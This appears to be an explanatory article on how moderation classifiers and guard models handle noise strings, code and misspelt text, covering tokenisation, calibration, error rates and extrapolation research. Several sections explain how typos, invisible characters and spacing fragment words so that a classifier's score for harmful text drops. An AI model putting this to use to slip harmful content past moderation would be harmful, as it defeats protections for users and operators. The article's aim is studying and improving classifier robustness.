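# Noise, symbol strings and other unusual text: do moderation classifiers fail on it?

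## What counts as unusual text, and what does a moderation classifier do with it?

A moderation classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a score or verdict on whether the text breaks a content policy, the list of things a service does not allow, such as threats or instructions for a crime. Social networks run these classifiers on posts. Companies that offer chatbots run them on users' requests and the chatbot's replies, and a classifier used this way is called a guard model. Almost all of these models learned from labelled examples, most of which are ordinary writing, but users also send code, error logs, formulas, accidental or deliberate misspellings, and sometimes strings with no meaning at all. A classifier that misjudges such text can pass a harmful message or flag a harmless one.

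### From message to action

A moderation classifier's tokeniser first splits a message, such as "The library closes at nine", into tokens, which are often short whole words or pieces of longer ones, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Changing a few characters changes the tokens, so a misspelled word may reach the model as several fragments. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and updates that list layer by layer based on the other tokens. A small final component reduces these lists to a single score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the message as harmful and takes whatever action the operator has chosen for harmful messages.

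Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wrote these steps out for a classifier that screens requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. From a middle layer of the language model they take one vector of numbers for each token, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A probe $f$, which is a small classifier trained on such vectors, maps them to a single number. The function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the system intervenes if

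$$\sigma(f(x_1, \dots, x_n) + b) > \tau$$

where $b$ is a learned constant and $\tau$ is the threshold. In the simplest version, $f$ computes a weighted sum for each token and averages the results, so a short harmful passage in a long text can disappear in the average. One of the team's own designs keeps the highest-scoring tokens instead. The threshold is a matter of choice: Kramár and colleagues picked theirs to minimise a weighted sum of errors, with false alarms on unrelated traffic weighted most heavily.

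OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free moderation service, shows an example of the model's output. The input is an image, a frame from a war film, but the output for text has the same fields. The model gave the image 0.86 for violence, which it flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it did not. Developers then decide whether to filter the content, send it to a reviewer or act against the account. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

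### Small classifiers and language models used as guards

A small trained classifier learns one fixed policy from labelled examples and outputs only scores. OpenAI's first moderation system worked this way. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how they replaced the output layer that a lightweight GPT model used to predict the next token with eight small networks, one for each category of harm.

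A language model used as a guard keeps its ability to write. It receives the message together with instructions, and answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual way of turning that answer into a score. The model assigns a raw value $z$ to every token it could write next, and the score uses only the values of the two verdict words:

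$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and any probability the model gave to other words is ignored. A string of random characters therefore gets a probability of being unsafe, just as a sentence does. Existing guards still work by predicting a single verdict token, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026). Some offer a third label, but it isn't meant for meaningless text. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Qwen (2025), sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, where "controversial" covers content on which policies disagree.

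Other language-model guards take the policy as part of the input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through a written policy before it labels a text. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it in cases such as when developers lack the samples to train a good classifier for each risk. It may therefore suit unusual text, since few people have labelled collections of it. But classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Reasoning is also slow. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed two guards for text and images. The one that writes out its reasoning took about 10 seconds per verdict, while the one that computes a score in a single pass took 68 milliseconds.

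To reduce costs, operators often run a small classifier first. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model assesses. Kramár and colleagues use a full language model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. With the language model handling fewer than 10% of requests, the probe and language model together missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. But if the small classifier wrongly gives an unusual text an extreme score, the stronger model never checks it.

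### Three kinds of unusual text

Out-of-distribution text is text of a kind that was rare or absent in the classifier's training data. The term is relative to that data, so a server log is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on tweets but not for one trained on server logs.

Researchers usually sort unusual text by what has changed. *DeepLens* (2023), which presents a tool for finding out-of-distribution text, separates covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) uses a further division for language. A background shift changes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as genre, while a semantic shift changes the relevant ones. These distinctions help, but for moderation it is more useful to ask what the right verdict would be, and the answer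 differs between noise strings, non-prose text and altered text.

Altered text has changed spelling, characters or spacing but is still readable to a person, as in "Th3 libary cl0ses at nine." The original label still applies, so this is a fairly pure form of covariate shift, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes deliberate perturbations among its examples of that shift. Altered text is also the easiest kind of unusual text to test, since a researcher can alter labelled texts, keep the labels and count how many verdicts change. The method is limited because enough alteration makes the text unreadable to people, and then the original label means little.

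Non-prose text, such as code, formulas, logs and encoded data, has a meaning but does not consist of ordinary sentences. On a Unix computer, the command `kill 4312` stops the program with that number, so the right verdict is "safe" despite the word "kill". With harmless non-prose text like this, the only possible error is a false alarm. Code can also be harmful and should then be classified as "harmful", but it can be hard to tell from harmless code. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with an attack closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend computer systems.

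A noise string, such as "vq8 ]zt lampo 44x rrw" or the word salad "window seven although the purple under", carries no meaning. There may be no right verdict for it. One can argue for "safe", because the string breaks no policy and has none of the content described by the 13 categories in OpenAI's guide. But an operator may prefer "cannot tell", since what looks like noise may be encoded data that nobody has decoded yet. Anyone who tests a classifier on noise strings therefore has to decide which answer is right before counting errors.

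### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful messages that it misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that are flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. The same calculation for the harmless class gives 0.96, and macro-F1, the average over the two classes, is 0.84. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5%, only 3.5 points above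 what a classifier that never flagged anything would reach.

All of these figures depend on where the operator sets the boundary between safe and unsafe text. Qwen tested the largest Qwen3Guard model with controversial texts counted as unsafe, then as safe. The switch to safe raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.83 on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.76 on Aegis, another safety test.

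F1 also hides whether a classifier's errors are mostly misses or false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that a language model processes. One detector missed many attacks in code but raised few false alarms there. Another still caught attacks in code but flagged much harmless legal text. A single F1 score for unfamiliar domains hid both problems. An operator would want to know about each, since the first lets attacks through and the second blocks legitimate users.

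Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to the label it chose. With a score of 0.97 for "harmful" it is 97%, and with a score of 0.03 it is also 97%, this time for "harmless". Calibration is how well such probabilities match the facts. If a classifier gives 1,000 verdicts at 95% confidence, about 950 of them should be right; if only 800 are, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

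$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

Liu and colleagues measured this for nine guard models and found them generally overconfident. Of the models they tested on users' requests, WildGuard had the lowest average error, at 14.4%. On requests disguised to defeat safeguards, WildGuard reached an F1 of 0.93 but had a calibration error of 34.9%, so a classifier can label text well and still give those labels poor probabilities. Newer models do somewhat better. Lek and colleagues report errors of 8.75% for their own guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

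Calibration matters because a confidence of 55% on a strange text would signal that the label is uncertain. Some guards rarely give such intermediate scores. Na found that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, which left almost no scores in between for a threshold to separate. When the false positive rate was held to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Why overall accuracy says little about rare text

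Suppose that 1% of messages are unusual, and that a classifier is right on 99% of the ordinary ones but only half of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 98.5%. This is only half a percentage point below its accuracy on ordinary messages, so the failure is easy to overlook or attribute to chance, even though the classifier does no better than a coin toss on the unusual ones. Counting errors on unusual messages separately would help reveal the failure, and so would testing on a larger share of them. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about ten unusual ones, and five errors in ten are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between roughly 20% and 80%.

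OpenAI faced the same problem with rare cases in building the moderation system it described in 2022, though there the rare texts were harmful ones. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled requests. When they checked their human labellers on randomly chosen texts, agreement could be arbitrarily high because nearly all the texts were harmless. They switched to checking, for each category, ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%, and computed F1 on those.

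In the same account, Markov and colleagues gave an early description of a wider problem, that public training data do not look like real traffic. The public collections held mostly short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, while OpenAI's users sent much longer ones, frequently with worked examples for the language model to imitate. They measured the effect on real traffic with a score from 0 to 1 that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. For self-harm, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding a further 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621.

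The early models learned some accidental patterns from their training data. They gave high hate scores to texts containing the symbol "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The team also deleted tokens from training texts for as long as the score stayed above 0.8, which shortened the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. In the rest, the team found that irrelevant symbols such as full stops had contributed to the score. It also noted that the model did not handle typos well.

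Classifiers still learn what a data source looks like. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. Eleven were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those 11, recognising the source was enough to know the label. On new samples from the training datasets, a detector ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the figure was 91.2%. If formatting alone can cause this gap, a good result on a standard test is weak evidence about text whose format appears in none of the datasets.

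OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024 and builds on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes its scores as calibrated to the probability of a violation. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the most detailed description of the model, says that the training data combine real-world texts stripped of identifying details, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples, which directly addresses the 2022 complaint. It reports results by category of harm, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content on the same 0-to-1 measure, from the tests available at the model's release. None of these results concerns noise strings, code or altered spelling.

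The service also has no way to report that a text made no sense. According to OpenAI's guide, an image sent without text scores 0 in the categories that cover only text. A developer can tell that this 0 is not a judgement of the image, because the response lists which inputs each score applies to. The response has no similar field for noise strings, so a score near 0 for one looks the same as a score near 0 for a sentence about the library's closing time.

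## Why can a few changed characters alter the verdict?

People usually read misspelt text without much effort. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) note in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, that readers still recognise a word when its inner letters are rearranged. A moderation classifier, however, receives only token numbers, and changing one letter can replace every number that represented the word.

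### How a tokeniser cuts up a word

Most language models build their vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens, with byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. The procedure splits a large collection of text into bytes, the units in which computers store characters (an unaccented English letter takes one byte). It joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token, then recounts with that token included and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. To cut up a new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the learned joins in the same order. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces.

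A real tokeniser has thousands of joins, but four are enough to follow one word. Suppose they are, in order, a + p, p + l, pl + e and ap + ple:

| Join | "apple" | "apepl" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a p p l e | a p e p l |
| a + p | ap p l e | ap e p l |
| p + l | ap pl e | ap e pl |
| pl + e | ap ple | ap e pl |
| ap + ple | apple | ap e pl |

The misspelling has the same five letters, but no "e" follows "pl", so the last two joins never apply and one familiar token becomes three fragments. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, give the same three fragments as an example of how a language model's tokeniser can split "apepl". They also tested invisible characters. When one follows every letter, no two letters are adjacent, so none of the joins applies. In their example, "the" becomes six tokens, three letters and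 three invisible characters. By the same rule, "apple" becomes ten, although it looks unchanged on screen.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that changing one character affected 2.7 to 3.7 tokens across five families of tokenisers, while deleting a whole word affected only 1.0 to 1.7. Some misspellings have their own token, however. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite*, a tokeniser is likely to have a token for "teh" if it was built from web pages that often contain it, but not if it was built from carefully edited text.

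### What a model learns about fragments

A model learns one vector for each token from the texts in which the token occurs. "Apple" occurs near words about fruit, baking and computers, so its vector carries those associations. "Ap" is a piece of many unrelated words, so its vector can carry little about any of them. If a fragment is also rare, training has adjusted its vector only a few times. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that alters text for testing, gives this as the reason typos weaken a model's representation of a term. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) predicts the same effect from keyboard slips and swapped letters.

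Fragments can also be words with their own meanings. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") with a spacing error. The tokeniser of mBERT, a multilingual model, splits it into "gün", "s", "ay" ("moon" or "month") and "ısı" ("heat").

Tao and colleagues tested how changes to text affect BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, small models of a kind that developers often turn into text classifiers. They gave all three the same further training, then scored how well each judged the similarity of two sentences. With 10% of characters replaced at random, the models kept 49% to 55% of their original score. With 10% of words deleted, they kept 85% to 90%. The comparison is a little unfair, because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. A fourth model, which reads single characters and so has no larger tokens to break, kept 70%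 of its score when characters were replaced, compared with an average of 53% for the other three. Since it still lost 30%, broken tokens seem to account for only part of the other models' loss. The rest probably comes from the wrong letters themselves.

### Verdicts that rest on a few words

Fragmentation matters most when a verdict depends on a few words. A simple classifier might give each token a weight, add the weights to a constant of −2, and apply the squeezing function σ to the sum. If a known insult has a weight of +4 and ordinary words have weights of 0, a message with the insult scores σ(−2 + 4) = 0.88, well above a threshold of 0.5. If an altered spelling splits the insult into two fragments with weights of 0.1 each, the score drops to σ(−2 + 0.2) = 0.14 and the classifier misses the message.

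Odd symbols can also make a classifier flag harmless text. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and a symbol occurs in 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. A classifier that sets its weights by these odds gives the symbol a weight of ln(90/10), or about +2.2. A harmless message that totals −2 without the symbol then scores σ(−2 + 2.2) = 0.55 with it, and the classifier flags it. The high hate scores that OpenAI's early moderation model gave to texts containing "#" fit this pattern.

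Neural classifiers also use context, so they need not be this brittle, but some evidence suggests that even large models judge offensiveness partly by conspicuous words. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compared how five language models and five native speakers rated 100 derogatory expressions in Bangla (Bengali) on a scale from 1 to 5. The models gave 5.0 to a mild idiom that mentions a body part, which the speakers rated 1.0. They gave an average of only 3.0 to a graphic threat spread over several clauses, which the speakers rated 5.0. In a separate test with 501 expressions, four of the five models refused to discuss the most explicit sexual ones, but none refused certain dehumanising insults that contain no sexual words.

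Habib and colleagues conclude that the models' safety behaviour depends on surface form. The ratings fit this conclusion, though the models may also have lacked information about how Bangla speakers use these expressions. The evidence is also indirect because these are general language models answering questions. Small classifiers trained on labelled examples could rely on single words more or less than these models do.

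### Putting the word back together

A broken word loses its weight only if the model cannot reassemble it, and large language models often can. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed correctly spelt questions to three models one letter at a time and searched the models' layers for the whole words. At each layer and each letter, they listed the five vocabulary tokens that best matched the internal vector. If $T$ is the set of tokens in the normally cut text and $P$ is the set of all listed tokens, the recovery score of the layer is

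$$R = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}$$

At the best layer, the score ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the model and the set of questions. To test whether the models used the recovered words, the team subtracted from each internal vector the part that pointed towards that word. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from the early layers onward, but hardly changed when they started at a late layer, presumably because the model had already used the words by then.

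Reading text letter by letter lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 2.3 to 9.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 31 to 36 for Llama-3.2-3B. The recovery score does not explain Llama's larger drop, since the Llama model recovered more of the words than the Qwen model did. Recovery can also be incomplete. *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports that models can fail to treat two ways of splitting the same text as equivalent.

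### Typos, shuffled letters and invisible characters

Yang and colleagues changed only the cutting and left the spelling alone. Zhuo and colleagues changed the text itself. They took GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, altered the wording of each problem and counted correct answers. Their "typo" condition is harsher than its name, because every selected word gets four edits: a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion. In the shuffle condition all letters of a selected word change places at random. The third condition adds one, two or three invisible characters after each visible one. Some of the results, in percent of problems solved:

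| Text of the problem | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 59.0 |
| Typos in 30% of words | 74.8 | 48.2 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Typos in all words | 16.0 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| All words shuffled | 90.4 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.8 |
| One invisible character each | 88.5 | 43.4 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| Three invisible characters each | 70.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

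DeepSeek-Reasoner solved nine in ten problems in which every word longer than two letters was scrambled, which most people could hardly read. This is the strongest evidence that a large model can solve problems despite fragmented tokens. Zhuo and colleagues also tested fragmentation without noise by leaving the spelling intact and forcing one token per character. Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4% of the problems and Llama-3.1-70B solved 88.3%. Cutting each word at a random point lowered both models' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

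The larger losses must therefore come mostly from what the alterations do to the letters. Shuffling keeps all of them, while typos remove some and replace others. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) had already found that adding, deleting and replacing characters hurt models more than reordering them. But tokenisation can make things worse, because joining the wrong characters can do more damage than joining none. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter "A" after each character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokeniser had often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter, and a single "A" was no longer worse than two once the researchers forced one token per character.

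Zhuo and colleagues explain the models' successes by two kinds of recovery. In explicit recovery, the model first writes out a clean copy of the problem in its answer. With one invisible character per visible one, Qwen3-30B did this in 67% of its answers, although two thirds of the copies contained errors. It solved 93% of the problems it copied correctly and 28% of those it copied wrongly. Perhaps the easier problems were also easier to copy, but telling the model to remove the noise first also raised its accuracy from 43% to 66%, and showing it a worked example raised it to 79%. With three invisible characters per visible one, the same example raised accuracy only from 2.6% to 8.5%, and under heavy typos an instruction to rewrite the problem did not help.

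Implicit recovery happens inside the model before it writes anything. In its clean copies, Qwen3-30B wrote "the" as a single token rather than spelling it out, which suggests that it had already identified the word. In a related model, some components that pass information between tokens concentrated on the visible characters. Zhuo and colleagues did not trace the process in detail, but it resembles the word recovery that Yang and colleagues found and tested by intervention.

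A guard that returns its verdict in a single pass can use only implicit recovery, while a guard that reasons in writing could use both kinds. Results on mathematics problems may also overstate how well models recover the original text. The typos and shuffles left all digits unchanged, and GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen a problem before and recognised it from its numbers.

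### Confusion that looks like safety

Habib and colleagues also put spaces between the characters of 53 derogatory Bangla expressions and their nearest English equivalents, then asked the same five models what each expression meant. The share of correct explanations fell from 89.06% to 76.23% in Bangla and from 96.98% to 87.55% in English.

With the spaces added, the models also repeated the Bangla expression less often, in 68.68% of answers instead of 92.83%. Habib and colleagues count repetition as a safety failure, so the models' safety score improved. They call this improvement a "containment mirage" because, when they read the answers, they found confused replies, nonsense and answers that broke off. A moderation test that counts only harmful outputs would likewise give a better score to a model that failed to understand the text.

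Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the English results. Repetition fell even further in English, to 45.28%, but the models still explained seven in eight expressions correctly. Some models may have explained an expression without repeating it.

Spacing did only slightly more damage in Bangla than in English, with a further loss of 3.4 points, or about nine answers out of 265. The models differed far more from one another. In Bangla, gpt-oss-120b lost nothing and gpt-4o-mini lost 26 points. The study nevertheless presents the damage from spacing as a problem of languages with little training data.

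### When fragmentation matters

*TokSuite* provides better evidence on language. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers, then asked them simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, which native speakers had altered in realistic ways. With typos, scanning errors and similar noise, the models lost on average 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in the other languages. The script matters too. In the Bangla study, gpt-oss-120b explained 79% of the expressions in Bangla script but 96% when the whole question was in Latin letters, probably because it had seen more text of that kind.

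Larger models lose less accuracy, at least among models from one developer. When correctly spelled text was split into one token per character, the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B fell from 59% to 24%, while that of Qwen3-32B, a model about fifty times larger, fell only from 96% to 93%. Altıntaş and colleagues found a weaker effect when they trained three sizes of one model in the same way. The average loss of accuracy over all their alterations was 26% at 300 million and at 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and 22% at 7 billion. Size made a clear difference only for noise.

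Training can matter as much as size. Zheng and colleagues gave correctly spelt text, one character per token, to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over 20 tests, Qwen-2.5 kept 91% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 79% and OLMo-2 62%. All three had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to answer requests. Models without this training produced garbled text, apparently because they imitated what looked like misspellings, even though they had grasped some of the meaning. In *StochasTok*, Sims and Foster (2025) found that splitting tokens at random during training made models better at tasks that depend on the letters inside words, such as counting letters.

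The models Zheng and colleagues tested also kept less of their performance when they had to name an answer option directly than when they could write a short answer. Llama-3.1 kept 77% in the first case and 83% in the second. A guard that must immediately reply "safe" or "unsafe" is closer to the first case. Fragmentation is therefore most dangerous for a small classifier trained on clean text, especially outside English. A large guard can often reassemble the fragments, but it will also do worse when letters are missing or wrong.

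## What does a neural network predict far from its training data?

Almost all the fragments in a noise string are ones a classifier has learned little about, but it still computes a score from them. Two results about neural networks seem to imply opposite scores. One is that a network becomes almost certain of some class as an input moves away from the training data, and the other is that its prediction drifts towards a cautious guess that doesn't depend on the input. Most of the evidence for both comes from images, so it is not obvious how they apply to text.

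### Confidence that grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the first result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. A unit is on when it passes its sum along and off when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score follows a single linear formula of this kind.

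Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit. Probabilities depend only on these gaps. With two classes,

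$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(f_{\text{harmful}} - f_{\text{harmless}})$$

where each $f$ is a class score, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

A network with one input and two units shows the effect. Suppose the units are max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 3 − x), the gap in favour of "harmful" is half the first minus half the second, and all training inputs lie between 1 and 3. In that range both units are on, the gap is x − 2, and the probability of "harmful" runs from 0.27 to 0.73. Beyond 3 the second unit is off and the gap is (x − 1)/2, so the probability keeps rising as x moves away from the training data, reaching 0.88 at x = 5, 0.993 at x = 11 and 0.99995 at x = 21.

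The theorem needs an unlimited range of inputs, but Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They scaled up the pixel values in images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour images. The scaled images were no longer valid, but when the team moved the pixel values back into the permitted range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

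Unscaled noise had a milder effect. The digit classifier's average confidence was 99% on real digits and 46% on blurred noise, which is still far above the 10% of an even guess among its ten classes. One of the colour classifiers averaged 95% on real images and 83% on blurred noise.

### A guess that ignores the input

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that such a drop in confidence follows a general pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend towards the best constant guess, the single answer that a network would give if it had to answer every training example alike:

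$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $L$ is the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which charges $-\ln p$ when the correct label had probability $p$. If a share $q$ of the examples is harmful, a constant guess of $p$ for "harmful" costs on average

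$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With 5% harmful examples, a guess of 0.05 costs 0.20 per example and a guess of 0.5 costs 0.69. For a classifier, then, the best constant guess is the label mix of its training data.

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds biases, which are the same for every input. In the proposed explanation, training adapts the weights to the directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input produces vectors that point partly in other directions, where multiplying by the weights gives smaller values, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases dominate the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in image classifiers. They also calculated what the networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the mix of labels in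 the training data.

The mathematical analysis covers only a simplified kind of ReLU network, in which the final bias depends on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The bias therefore reflects the overall label mix only if these examples have the same mix. They may well not in moderation, where a collection with 5% harmful texts could have borderline cases that are half harmful.

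The experiments cover eight datasets, seven of them image datasets, with shifts such as blurring, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from another country. The more easily a separate model could tell the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the predictions came to the constant guess. For the one text dataset, Kang and colleagues trained DistilBERT on some users' Amazon reviews and tested it on other users' reviews. To strengthen the shift, they kept only the test reviews that it misclassified. This selection weakens the evidence, because a classifier is often less confident when it is wrong, even on familiar text. The reviews were also ordinary prose, which is very different from random characters.

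Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, they altered images of digits using a calculation designed to mislead the classifier, and the internal signals became stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. In the second, random specks on photographs of faces made an age-estimating network predict higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Similarly, if a moderation classifier has learned to treat a symbol as a sign of harm, as OpenAI's early moderation model did with "#", a meaningless string full of that symbol could get a high score instead of a cautious one.

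### Does either result carry over to text?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compare the two results and conclude that each is correct in its own setting. Unlimited growth in a network's scores occurs without normalisation, a step that rescales internal vectors to a standard size, while high-dimensional inputs and normalisation favour the constant guess. They also mention that probabilities cannot exceed 1, but this does not resolve the conflict, because Hein's theorem is itself about probabilities and only the scores used to compute them need to grow.

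The theorem does not cover GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that language models often use. GELU's smoothness alone probably offers little protection. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to compute the square of a number, and in 14 of them the output kept growing as the input moved beyond the training range in either direction.

The finite vocabulary matters more. Neither Hein's nor Kang's team examined this, so what follows is inference from how text models work. A user can choose tokens but cannot multiply a token's vector by 1,000. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, the number of possible inputs is enormous but finite, so text has no equivalent of scaling an input by an $\alpha$ that grows without limit. Repeating a token does not have the same effect as scaling, because the attention layers that combine tokens take weighted averages, which do not grow with the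 number of copies.

If a classifier adds up token weights without averaging them, however, a long noise string can act much like a scaled input. In the simple additive classifier described earlier, with its constant of −2, a symbol with a weight of only 0.5 produces σ(−2 + 5), or 0.95, when it occurs ten times.

Normalisation also limits a network's confidence. Layer normalisation, the usual form in text models, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their spread. It turns both (2, 4, 9) and (200, 400, 900) into about (−1.02, −0.34, 1.36). Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, conclude that confidence can't grow without limit in networks with this step, because everything computed from the normalised vector is bounded.

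Whether normalisation limits the output of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, depends on where it is applied. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that normalisation inside the network does not limit the output by itself. Each block adds its result to a running vector, and a large value in that vector can pass from block to block without being normalised. Normalisation just before the output does limit it.

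Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained with squared error keeps the network's average output bounded, even far from the training data. They also show that some networks with layer normalisation fit their training data well but have unbounded outputs. The guarantee therefore depends on which of the many well-fitting networks the training process finds.

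A classifier with bounded scores can still be extremely confident. After plain layer normalisation, a vector of 768 numbers, a common size in small text classifiers, has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7. If the output layer computes the gap between two classes' scores by multiplying this vector by a weight vector of length 1, the gap can reach 27.7, which gives a probability about a trillionth below 1. The design of text models therefore does not rule out near-certainty about noise strings, although Hein's theorem gives no reason to expect it.

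Kang's mechanism could still operate with normalisation, because a vector of standard length can point in directions to which the next weights barely respond. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in image networks with and without layer normalisation. There is less evidence for text. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) reports that when RoBERTa was trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, its confidence distinguished reviews from foreign text better than chance, but the two ranges of confidence overlapped, which is consistent with an incomplete drift.

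Kang's first exception may not apply to text either. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) studied texts in which an automatic search had replaced words with synonyms until a BERT or RoBERTa classifier's prediction changed. The classifiers were less confident on these texts than on ordinary ones, whereas Kang's misleading images had stronger signals. The lower confidence is probably because the search stops once the prediction changes, which leaves the text just across the decision boundary.

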